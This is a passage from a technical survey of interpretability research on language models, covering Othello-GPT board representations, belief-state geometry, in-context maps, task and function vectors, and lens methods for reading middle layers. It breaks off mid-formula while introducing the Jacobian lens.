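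The team then set the neurons for one pattern to zero. In 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value. The same happened in 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. These figures exclude the squares next to the four starting discs, where the effect was less specific. The neurons matter for their own patterns, but in most positions other components kept the move's probability above that level. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits Maar found that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't work by such rules.

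Othello-GPT can contain both many local rules and a single model of the game, though some people conclude from results like these that it has only the local rules. Rules like the one for A4 help build the pattern of "mine", "yours" and "empty", and the rules for legal moves in layers 5 and 6 depend on that pattern. The local rules are a better reason to doubt that Othello-GPT works in every position. If each rule covers only a few squares, Othello-GPT may fail in an unusual position where too few rules apply or several are wrong at once.

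Studies of other models and methods report similar results, with some caveats. Singh and colleagues report that Hazineh and others found a linear board pattern even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and that the pattern grew stronger with depth. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on an Othello model of the usual size. In the first layer, the latents that best predicted the board concerned corners and edges. Latents that predicted whether a disc was safe from flipping for the rest of the game were most common in layers 2 to 4. Du and colleagues allow that these latents may simply represent occupied corners and edges, since corner discs are always safe and the latents varied between runs. It would be surprising for a model trained on random moves to represent safety, which matters mainly for winning.

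Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model made an illegal prediction less than 0.1% of the time. They also found that a linear map could closely align the activations of different models, which they see as stronger evidence for a board model than the earlier probes. But they took the activations from the last layer, where models that predict the same legal moves should be similar whether or not they represent the board in the same way. The models also did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row, with error rates of 3 to 6% for random games and 22 to 37% for games between people.

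### Testing whether the whole board is coherent

A probe can be right about almost every square while the model's moves don't fit any single board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore tested the outputs. They describe a world as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which tokens can follow in each state and which state each token leads to. A model that tracks these states should meet two requirements:

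- Compression: if two sequences lead to the same state, the model allows the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: if two sequences lead to different states, the model allows different continuations wherever the states differ.

In Othello, players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. A model that tracks the board should predict the same legal moves for both orders, while one that relies on the last few moves may not.

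The model trained on random games did well on both measures, but the one trained on championship games didn't. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by replacing some of each model's moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship model failed immediately.

The championship model could score low and still have a coherent board, because strong players avoid many legal moves and a good model of their games should give those moves a low probability. This explains the detour results less easily, because after a detour the model fails to continue with legal moves. A more likely explanation is that random games include many positions that good players never reach, so they train the model on more of the world. The models differ in the range of positions they can handle, which ordinary test games between strong players wouldn't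 reveal.

The same study tested large language models on logic puzzles about who sits where. The models often answered correctly when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but none scored above 0.60 on recall for distinction, the share of the real differences between two states that a model's answers reflect. The models therefore didn't need a coherent picture of the possible arrangements to answer the easy cases correctly.

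Because these tests measure only outputs, they can't show where a failure occurs. The activations might contain an inconsistent board, or a consistent one that later layers use incorrectly. Distinguishing these cases requires both a probe and an intervention on the same failing positions.

### Tracking a state that the text doesn't settle

The moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, but most text leaves some of what it describes uncertain. For example, the first line of a review may not reveal whether the reviewer liked the book, so the best prediction of the next word has to account for both possibilities.

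A hidden Markov model is a simple source of such text. It moves at random between a few states and emits a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used one called Mess3, which has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. They give its settings in a forum post of the same title. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own token (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

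An observer who knows these numbers starts with equal probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. The table shows the updated probabilities after the tokens A and B.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| After the next move between states | 77.3% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Probability that this state emits B | 7.5% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
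| After B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

The last row comes from multiplying the two rows above it and dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If η is the row of current probabilities, the whole update is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

Each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of moving from one state to another and emitting the token x. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. The set of state probabilities is called a belief state, although the term doesn't imply that a model believes anything in the human sense. Token order matters, since B followed by A gives 59.3% for state 1 and 35.5% for state 2.

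Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Seeing a token moves every point towards that token's corner, which squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy. Three possible tokens give three copies, two tokens in a row give nine, and longer sequences give copies within copies. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, and the theory predicts its exact shape before any model is trained.

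Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with activations of 64 numbers on Mess3, and fitted a linear map from its last layer to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. This shape emerged gradually during training, and remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

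This is an impressive prediction, but Mess3 isn't a strong test of whether the model represents anything beyond the next token. With three states and three tokens, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the last layer of any good predictor must contain it in some form.

In other processes, observers can hold different beliefs about the process's state and still make the same next-token prediction. In a sequence that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, an observer who has seen nothing gives 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next. An observer who has seen 01 does too, but also knows that the token after that will be 0.

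The team tested this with a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The last layer alone no longer contained the full beliefs, but a linear map could read them from the activations of all layers together. Distances between the model's activation patterns closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² of 0.95) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). So the earlier layers keep information about later tokens, and the final layers can drop whatever isn't needed to predict the next one.

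### How attention builds a belief

Each Bayesian update starts from the previous belief, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once and can't wait for the belief at the position before. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one attention layer can do instead. It can start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each token:

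belief ≈ π + Σ (correction for the token at position s, faded by its distance)

Here π is the belief before any tokens. For Mess3, each step multiplies the corrections by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. If x is 0.15, a correction shrinks to 55%, 30% and 17% of its original size after one, two and three steps.

The formula can't be exactly right, because it sums a separate correction for each token that doesn't depend on the tokens around it. With the numbers in the table above, B raises the probability of state 2 from 33% to 85% if it is the first token, but only from 85% to 97% if it follows another B.

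In single-layer transformers, the attention weights followed the predicted decay, and the vectors the head moved between positions pointed to the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the approximate formula for intermediate settings. The MLP block then transformed it into the correct shape. A probe for the correct belief may therefore fit poorly partway through a model because the model hasn't finished calculating that belief.

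The theory also predicts when one attention head isn't enough. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and the effect of a token changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't reproduce this alternation. Models with one head learned an incomplete version of the beliefs and predicted worse than models with two heads, which learned the full version using heads whose outputs pointed in opposite directions.

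### Beliefs about several things at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, such as its topic, its language and the speaker's mood. A model could keep one joint belief over every combination of their values or a separate belief about each variable. Two variables with three values each have nine combinations, so a joint belief needs 8 numbers (the ninth follows from the rest), while two separate beliefs need 2 + 2 = 4.

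The difference grows quickly with the number of processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) combined five independent processes, for which a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10. The transformer received each combination of the five outputs as a single token, one of 432 possible tokens, with nothing to indicate that a token had parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Larger models with enough dimensions for the joint belief gave similar results.

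The team then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs inaccurate. A token that fits what the observer expected from the first process is probably genuine, which makes it better evidence about the other four, and separate beliefs lose this connection. Even so, the models first settled on about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When there was more noise, they later used more dimensions and their predictions improved. Separate subspaces are therefore weak evidence that the things they represent are independent in the world, especially early in training.

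### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

The vocabularies in these experiments have at most a few hundred tokens. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in English instead. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions at a time. Jerpelea arranged the directions in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the documents, and computed the correct beliefs about the active direction from the steered Gemma's probabilities.

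A linear probe on the best layer had an R² of 0.49. It picked the active direction for 58% of tokens, while an ideal observer would be right for 76%. A control model still reached 0.41 on the same documents, although it had no ring to learn because the steering in its training text jumped to any of the other seven directions. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction in the text. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference to knowledge of the ring. The two models scored the same before the first switch in a document, when such knowledge can't help.

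The experiment also exposed a more general problem with averaging activations. The average activations for the eight directions lay in a ring, in the right order. But just after a switch, the activations may still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Including such tokens pulls the averages of neighbouring directions together, which produces a ring even if the model doesn't represent one. Jerpelea therefore recomputed the averages using only tokens before the first switch. The ring was no longer visible in a plot of the two main axes of variation. But a circle in the correct order still explained 38% of the variation between the averages, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the correct order had no such advantage. The ring seems to be real, but it is a much smaller part of the activations than it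 appeared to be in the first plot.

### Maps that a model builds but doesn't use

The fruit grids are a different kind of world because the model first sees each arrangement in the prompt. Park and others showed in 2025 that after a long enough random walk, the activations for the words on a grid come to reflect the words' positions. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a map. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response.

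The experiments used grids and lines of 16 or 25 common words, and tested OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3. In one experiment, the models had to continue the walk. They reliably named a neighbour of the last word when the walk was part of their own reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The words' activations reflected the map about equally well in both cases.

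Success at continuing the walk is weak evidence that a model uses the map, because a long walk already contains most pairs of neighbours and the model can repeat one of them. The second experiment rules out this kind of repetition. As in the fruit task, the models had to infer a rule, such as moving two steps down, from a few examples. They scored about 40% on the smaller grid and generally did poorly on the larger one. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid. Those models could evidently learn the rule, so their difficulty was in getting the positions from the walk.

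Lepori and colleagues conclude that the maps are "largely inert", which seems a little too strong for the smaller grid. A random choice among the 16 words would be right about 6% of the time, and no pair that is two steps apart occurs in the walk, so accuracy of 40% suggests that the models used some information about positions. But the activations for the same words reflected the map less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk, so some of the map was missing where the model had to use it.

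The team also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which can write out their reasoning before answering. They did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. These models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. Nobody outside the companies that built them can examine the models' activations for a map.

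### What demonstrations change

In the study by Matsutani and colleagues, demonstrations on other grids led models to use the map more, although the map was no easier to decode. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families, and the gains levelled off as the number of demonstrations increased to 32. Demonstrations helped even when their grid had a different shape from the one in the question.

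The demonstrations also moved the activations. The team compared each fruit's activation with and without demonstrations, and found that the average shift was nearly perpendicular to the subspace that contained the map. This is not very surprising, because in a space of 2,560 dimensions, the width of the smallest model they examined, even a random direction makes an angle of about 88 degrees with a two-dimensional subspace.

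The shift also can't explain why a probe trained with demonstrations fails without them, because the probe uses only the distances between fruits, and moving every fruit by the same amount doesn't change those distances. Better evidence comes from probes trained with different numbers of demonstrations, which found different subspaces. The subspaces overlapped least between prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with some, and they changed less and less as the number of demonstrations grew. So the map itself moves to other directions and seems to settle there.

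Two other measurements suggest how the model starts to use the map. With demonstrations, the activations for fruits in the examples of the rule reflected the map more closely. Lepori and colleagues had found the map degraded in those activations. In the middle and later layers, attention from the end of the prompt also shifted from those examples towards the walk. Both findings are correlations, and Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers. Their removal test compared removing the map with removing random subspaces, but not with removing other information that the task requires.

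### Why one map is used and another isn't

Linear probes can read an Othello board, a belief state and a grid in a prompt, so decodability alone doesn't explain why models use one of these representations and not another. A plausible explanation is that it depends on how the model acquired them. In Othello-GPT, the layers that write the board and the layers that read it were trained on the same games, so they could come to use the same directions. The model has had no such training on a new grid in a prompt. It still forms a map of the grid, but later layers may not have learned to read that map to apply a rule like "two steps down". Demonstrations could help by showing how the task uses the positions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to train a model on many different grids and check whether the map then appears in the same directions with and without demonstrations.

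The apparent map may also come largely from the word order in the prompt. In a random walk, the word before "fig" is always one of its neighbours. If the activation at "fig" contains traces of that word, averaging over all occurrences of "fig" makes its average activation more like those of its neighbours, as happened in Jerpelea's ring. Such traces could reproduce much of the grid without the model having worked out any positions. This would fit both the good probe scores and the poor answers without demonstrations. Jerpelea's solution of using only tokens before the first move doesn't work here because every step of the walk is a move. Researchers could instead place the words in a neutral list after the walk and take the activations there.

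The belief-state studies are weakest on whether the model uses the beliefs. They compare activations with the correct beliefs and explain how attention computes those beliefs, but they don't change a belief to see whether the prediction changes to match. With Mess3, we can calculate exactly what the new prediction should be. After A followed by B, the probabilities of A, B and C as the next token are 35%, 50% and 15%. If we replace the belief in a middle layer with the one for B followed by A, the model should give A 50% and B 35%, and leave C at 15%.

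## Worked case: the pattern that carries the task

A language model usually continues "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →" with "slow". The prompt doesn't contain the word "opposite", so the model has to infer the task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The task is separate from the input, since "fast" could also be given a synonym or a translation. If an activation pattern carries the task, moving that pattern into a prompt without examples should make the model give opposites too. Two teams tested this in 2023 with different methods, and both largely succeeded.

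### The task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the pattern from the last arrow in the prompt. For opposites, the procedure works like this:

1. Write a prompt with several example pairs, followed by a dummy word and an arrow, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, old →".
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
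3. Run the model on "fast →" without examples, and replace the activation at the arrow after layer L with the task vector.
4. Check whether the model answers "slow".
5. Try different layers on a development set and keep the best one.

Without the dummy word, the saved activation might already contain "slow", and the team would be moving an answer instead of a task. Because the second prompt omits the examples, the layers after L can't attend to them.

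The original tests used 18 simple tasks with one-token answers and seven models of that time, with up to 30 billion parameters. The task vectors kept about 80 to 90% of the models' accuracy with examples, while the models reached only 10 to 20% without examples or a vector.

The opposites task has a higher baseline than most of these tasks. The last column shows how much of the gap between the first two conditions the vector closes.

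| Model | No examples | With examples | Task vector | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 43% | 78% | 68% | 71% |
| LLaMA 7B | 33% | 70% | 74% | 111% |
| LLaMA 13B | 19% | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 30B | 37% | 82% | 76% | 87% |

GPT-J often gives the opposite when it sees only a word and an arrow, so its vector contributes less than the 68% suggests.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt that added "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples repeated the last letter of a list and the vector was for repeating the first, the model gave the first letter 78% of the time. This result is weaker evidence, because LLaMA 7B gives the first letter 87% of the time without any examples. Overwriting the arrow's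 activation may only have removed the last-letter task, leaving the model with its default of giving the first letter.

### The function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a similar idea. They averaged GPT-J's activations at the end of many prompts for opposites and added the average to a prompt without examples, which produced the right opposite 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token:

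1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly. For each attention head, average its output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, as in "hot → short, tall → cold, fast →", so that the pairs no longer show a consistent relation.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the resulting increase in the probability of "slow".
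4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on prompts for opposites. The sum is the function vector for that task.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the end of "fast →", about a third of the way through the model.

For example, if replacing a head's output raises the probability of "slow" from 5% to 12%, the head's effect on that prompt is 7 percentage points. In GPT-J, the team kept 10 of the 448 heads. They used the same 10 for every task, but the heads' average outputs differ between tasks.

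Function vectors raised the models' average accuracy on six tasks. When the prompt contained no examples, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. When the prompt contained shuffled examples, GPT-J's rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. The tests included only words that the model gets right with ten examples, so these percentages measure how much of that ability the vector preserves. On opposites alone, GPT-J scored 48.2% with the function vector and no examples.

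Later comparisons found both methods less reliable than these results suggest. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) repeated the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues on five models from 2021 to 2023. On average, the models scored 90.8% with 15 examples, 75.8% with task vectors and 48.2% with function vectors. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, function vectors beat task vectors on translation (64% against 53%) but did worse on changing text to upper case (51% against 88%). A low score with one method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a task representation.

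Finding the heads also takes a lot of computation, since step 3 requires a separate run for every head. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, reduce this to a single run. They use a head's average attention between tokens to predict what it would normally add to the residual stream, and subtract this prediction from its actual output. A large difference means that the head is responding to something specific to the prompt. Adding up the differences for the heads where they are largest gives a function vector about as accurate as the original method's. However, a large difference doesn't always mean that a head carries the task, since some of the heads that deviate most from their average behaviour track positions in the text.

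### Where in the prompt the task appears

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that the task representation in Google's Gemma 3 models builds up unevenly as the model reads more examples. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. The researchers extracted task vectors from each of these formatting tokens and inserted them at the matching token of a prompt without examples. On most tasks, vectors from the colon just before the answer made the model perform the task, while vectors from the other tokens had almost no effect.

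Linear probes, however, identified which of 14 tasks the prompt contained with almost perfect accuracy from any of the formatting tokens. Vocabulary explains some of this, because a list of countries suggests a different task from a list of adjectives, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that share a vocabulary. The task can therefore be decoded throughout the prompt, while a pattern that can restore it appears at one colon, disappears, and appears again at the next answer.

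The contrast isn't absolute, because activations from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task when the team inserted them at the colon before the answer. Some tokens may therefore contain usable information about the task in a position where the model doesn't use it.

Vectors taken after more examples worked better for 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions were counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models counted more accurately as they saw more examples, but even after 32 examples the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting involves intermediate steps that the models don't compress into one activation.

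### A task vector as a blend of examples

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and acts like a single new example. The paper derives this from transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. The theory makes a testable prediction about which tasks a vector can't carry.

Let the blended example have input a and output b. In the simplified model, the prediction for a new input x is

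W x = b (a·x)

which is always a multiple of b. Now suppose that the task swaps x and y, so that W x = y and W y = x. Both x and y are then multiples of b, which means that y = c x for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = c y = c² x, so c is 1 or −1. The vector can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign.

To test this, the team combined simple tasks with their inverses. A case-swapping prompt, for example, contains both "a → A" and "B → b". They compared LLaMA 7B's accuracy when given ten examples to its accuracy when given a task vector.

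| Task | With examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Swap upper and lower case | 100% | 55% |
| Translate between English and French, both ways | 54% | 35% |
| Swap "go" and "going" | 80% | 41% |
| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Give the opposite | 83% | 73% |

Task vectors worked well in each direction separately, with 91% for lower to upper case and 99% for the reverse. In the mixed task, the model still chose the right letter but not the right case. Dong and colleagues expected copying and opposites to be exceptions because they assumed that the vectors for "happy" and "sad" are roughly x and −x.

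The results fit the prediction, but the theory rules out too much. If every output is a multiple of b, the vector also couldn't map both "hot" to "cold" and "tall" to "short" unless all four words lay on one line. The exception for opposites covers only one pair, so in real models later layers must do most of the mapping.

A simpler explanation for the failures is that the mixed examples show two tasks and the vector ends up between them. Giving opposites is the same task in both directions, so this problem doesn't arise. Prompts about famous couples, such as "Romeo → Juliet, Cleopatra → Antony", could help distinguish the two explanations. Naming the partner is one task in both directions, but the two names are unlikely to have opposite vectors. The theory predicts that a task vector would fail here, while the simpler explanation allows it to work.

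Some evidence supports the idea that the task vector is a blend of examples. Perturbing each example in turn showed that later examples contribute more to the vector, much as the theory predicts. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, models scored lower with one real example (64.3%) than with a task vector. A blend of many examples could well be more useful than any single one.

### Recognising a familiar task or copying a pattern

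A model can also learn from a prompt without representing the task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of several Markov chains, tables that give the probability of each next symbol after the current one. The task is to predict the next symbol of whichever chain produced the sequence.

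When there were few chains, the models memorised them and learned to recognise them. The team traced how this works by replacing the vector on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how far the prediction changed:

1. The first attention layer copies the preceding symbol to each position, so that every position has information about a pair of neighbours.
2. The first MLP block encodes these pairs.
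3. The second attention layer averages the encoded pairs over much of the sequence. The result is a vector that identifies the chain.
4. The second MLP block uses this vector to predict the next symbol according to that chain.

When there were many chains, the models learned a different circuit, an induction head. It finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts from the symbols that followed them. This requires no vector for the chain and works even for chains that weren't in the training data, but it needs a longer sequence to predict well. With an intermediate number of chains, models learned the induction head first and later switched to memorisation.

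The task of giving opposites resembles a memorised chain, since the model has already learned many opposites and only has to recognise what the examples have in common. A code invented for the prompt, in which "fig" means "7" and "plum" means "2", is closer to an unfamiliar chain. The model could look up earlier uses of "fig" without forming a task vector. The comparison is loose, because Gibson and colleagues studied tiny models of random symbols, and they also show that the recognition circuit can handle new chains in some architectures. Still, a failed search for a task vector may mean that the model is using the examples in another way.

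### Does the vector represent the task or trigger it?

Todd and colleagues describe function vectors as triggers that start a procedure in later layers. The alternative is that the vector simply shifts the model from one word to another, as in the well-known arithmetic with word embeddings. For opposites, a fixed shift v is impossible. It would have to satisfy

big + v = small and small + v = big

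and adding the two equations gives v = 0. The later layers must therefore do something different for each word. The effect of layer depth supports this too. Adding the vector near the end of the model has almost no effect, whereas a direct shift towards the answer should still work there.

The team also checked whether the vector just makes certain answers more likely. Converting GPT-J's vector for opposites into words gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". A new vector that matched the 100 most likely words scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. Matching the probabilities of all 50,000 words gave 39.6%, which isn't surprising because 50,000 probabilities almost completely determine a vector of 4,096 numbers. The top words are therefore not enough to reproduce the vector's effect, but the experiment can't show how much the vector contains beyond word probabilities.

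A trigger can still be a representation if the model uses it as information about which task to do. By the four conditions for a representation, the evidence is fairly good:

- **Information:** Task vectors from different examples of the same task form a cluster, separate from those of other tasks.
- **Use:** Inserting the vector makes the model do the task. Xiong and colleagues also cite a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that learning from examples depends mainly on function-vector heads and not on induction heads.
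- **Error:** A vector for the wrong task leads to the corresponding wrong answer, as with the "-ing" forms.
- **Range:** The vectors work on words outside the examples and in ordinary sentences.

The vector represents which task to do. The knowledge that "slow" is the opposite of "fast" is probably stored in the weights of other components.

Training can also produce vectors that trigger a task. Ding and colleagues trained two vectors on correct answers and added them to the input embeddings. With these vectors, the model scored 91.5% on the 18 tasks, slightly better than with 15 examples in the prompt. But like Hewitt's steering vectors, they may not resemble anything the model computes on its own.

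Their tests on questions about images also suggest that some of the gain from adding such vectors may come from setting the answer format rather than conveying the task. Before the team added the vectors, the first token of the correct answer often already ranked first among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. Adding just one of the two vectors was enough to make the model answer. Setting the format could also explain part of the effect on opposites, since GPT-J often produces an opposite when given a word and an arrow.

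### Examples and instructions

People usually write an instruction such as "Give the opposite of fast" instead of listing examples. Li and colleagues mention that Davidson and others obtained function vectors from instructions in 2025. Vectors from examples and vectors from instructions may differ even if both make the model give opposites. A vector from examples could also contain the answer format, such as a single lower-case word, which an instruction may not specify. To test for differences, researchers could compare which heads contribute to each vector and check whether removing one vector's direction also harms performance with the other kind of prompt.

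There is indirect evidence that examples do more than identify the task. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved 74.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when prompted to think step by step. Eight worked examples raised this to 89.4%, and a task vector raised it to 81.1%. The task was already clear without the examples, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing how to lay out a solution.

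A vector taken from examples can also override a prompt's text. Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's vector for opposites to sentences of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". The model then gave the opposite of x 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the vector.

### New sentences and harder tasks

A word that isn't among the examples is new to the prompt, but the model has probably seen it and its opposite many times in training. Whole sentences are a better test because they can combine familiar words in new ways. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses sentences from reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negating word, here "not", and another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates.

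The vectors preserved about 90% of GPT-J's performance and 80% of Qwen3-4B's at finding the negating word, but only between 0 and 50% at finding its scope. Long answers can't be the only reason for the weaker scope results, since the vectors also did poorly when the model had to give only the last word of the scope.

These percentages again leave out sentences that the model gets wrong with ten examples. For the negating word, both models scored only 62 to 64% with examples, about the same as a simple baseline, so the vector could be preserving a shortcut. For the last word of the scope, they scored 25% and 33% with examples, so only a small and unusual part of the test set remained.

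Tasks such as reversing a sequence are difficult for another reason. The examples may change how the model processes every token of the input, while a task vector changes only the last one. Xiong and colleagues show that the effect of examples on any attention head is exactly

u = w u′ + b

where u is the head's output with examples and u′ is its output if it ignores them. The number w is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head takes from the examples. If a head gives the examples 30% of its attention, w is 0.7. The team averaged w and b over several prompts and applied them throughout a prompt without examples.

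When reversing sequences in Llama 3.1 8B, this "task operator" scored 51.6%, slightly above the 48.4% the model scored with examples. Task vectors and function vectors each scored 6.3%. In Qwen3-4B, the operator scored 39.1%, but 7.8% when the team applied it only to the fixed formatting tokens. Much of the effect therefore comes from applying it to the input and output tokens.

The operator from Xiong and colleagues failed completely when they used only addition, without the scaling by w. This shows that their operator needs both parts. They also conclude that adding a vector isn't enough without scaling, which is too general, because function vectors use only addition and scored 94.5% on changing text to upper case in the same model.

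### Combining tasks

If task vectors represent separate parts of a task, it should be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words. To make GPT-J give the opposite of the last word, they computed

copy last word + opposite of first word − copy first word

| Task for the last word | Ten examples | Its own function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
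| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Change to a capital letter | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector for capitals did better than a prompt with ten examples, which suggests that choosing a word and transforming it can be separate parts of the representation. The method fails on some tasks, including opposites.

Li and colleagues tested prompts that ask for several tasks in a row, such as an opposite followed by a translation. Vectors from the colon before the answer mostly restored only the first task. Patterns for the later tasks appeared at the commas between answers, but inserting these patterns alone didn't fully restore those tasks. The model seems to spread a combined task over several tokens.

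### How failures show in the results

A single accuracy score can hide quite different problems, and each has its own sign.

| Problem | Sign in the results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model does the task by default | Accuracy is already high without a vector | LLaMA 30B gives the first letter of a list 96% of the time without a vector and 98% with one |
| The layer or token is wrong | Accuracy is near zero there but high elsewhere | Function vectors added near the end of the model |
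| The vector mostly promotes likely answers | A vector that matches only its top words also works | For capital cities in GPT-J, matching the top 100 words gives 58%, against 83% for the full vector |
| The examples mix two tasks | The content is right but the form is wrong | Swapping upper and lower case |
| The vector covers only the first step | The first answer is right and later ones are wrong | Several different tasks in a row |
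| The task needs intermediate steps | More examples help the model but not the vector | Counting fruits |
| The task changes how the model processes the whole input | Examples work but a vector at the last token doesn't | Reversing a sequence |
| The test leaves out most errors | The vector's score is high but accuracy with examples is low | Finding the negating word |

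## Reading middle layers without a hypothesis in advance

The methods described so far require researchers to choose a property in advance. A probe needs labels such as latitude, and a task vector needs examples of the task. These methods therefore miss any property that researchers don't think to look for. Other tools take any activation and return words, which can suggest hypotheses to test.

### The logit lens

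The simplest of these tools, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer. Its name comes from "logit", the term for a token's score before softmax. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and Geva and colleagues used the same step to get "football" and "quarterback" from the activation for Joe Montana.

The logit lens works only if the middle layers store concepts along the same directions as the last layer. Suppose the unembedding row for "basketball" is (1, 0), but layer 20 stores basketball along (0, 1). An activation of (0, 3) at layer 20 then strongly represents basketball, yet its dot product with the row is 0. The directions mostly match near the end of a model, so the logit lens is fairly reliable there and gets worse towards the early layers.

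The tuned lens tries to fix this by training a linear map for each layer, much like the corrections Lombardo and colleagues used. Each map is trained to predict the model's output, so it can learn to predict the answer instead of showing what the activation contains. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, with "Mars" lower on the list or absent.

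### From derivatives to a list of words

In the same July 2026 paper, Anthropic's researchers published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which corrects for the change of directions without training a predictor. It estimates which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if the activation changed slightly.

Let h be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let f be the final-layer activation at the same or a later position t′. A small change δ in h changes f by approximately

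change in f ≈ (∂f/∂h) δ

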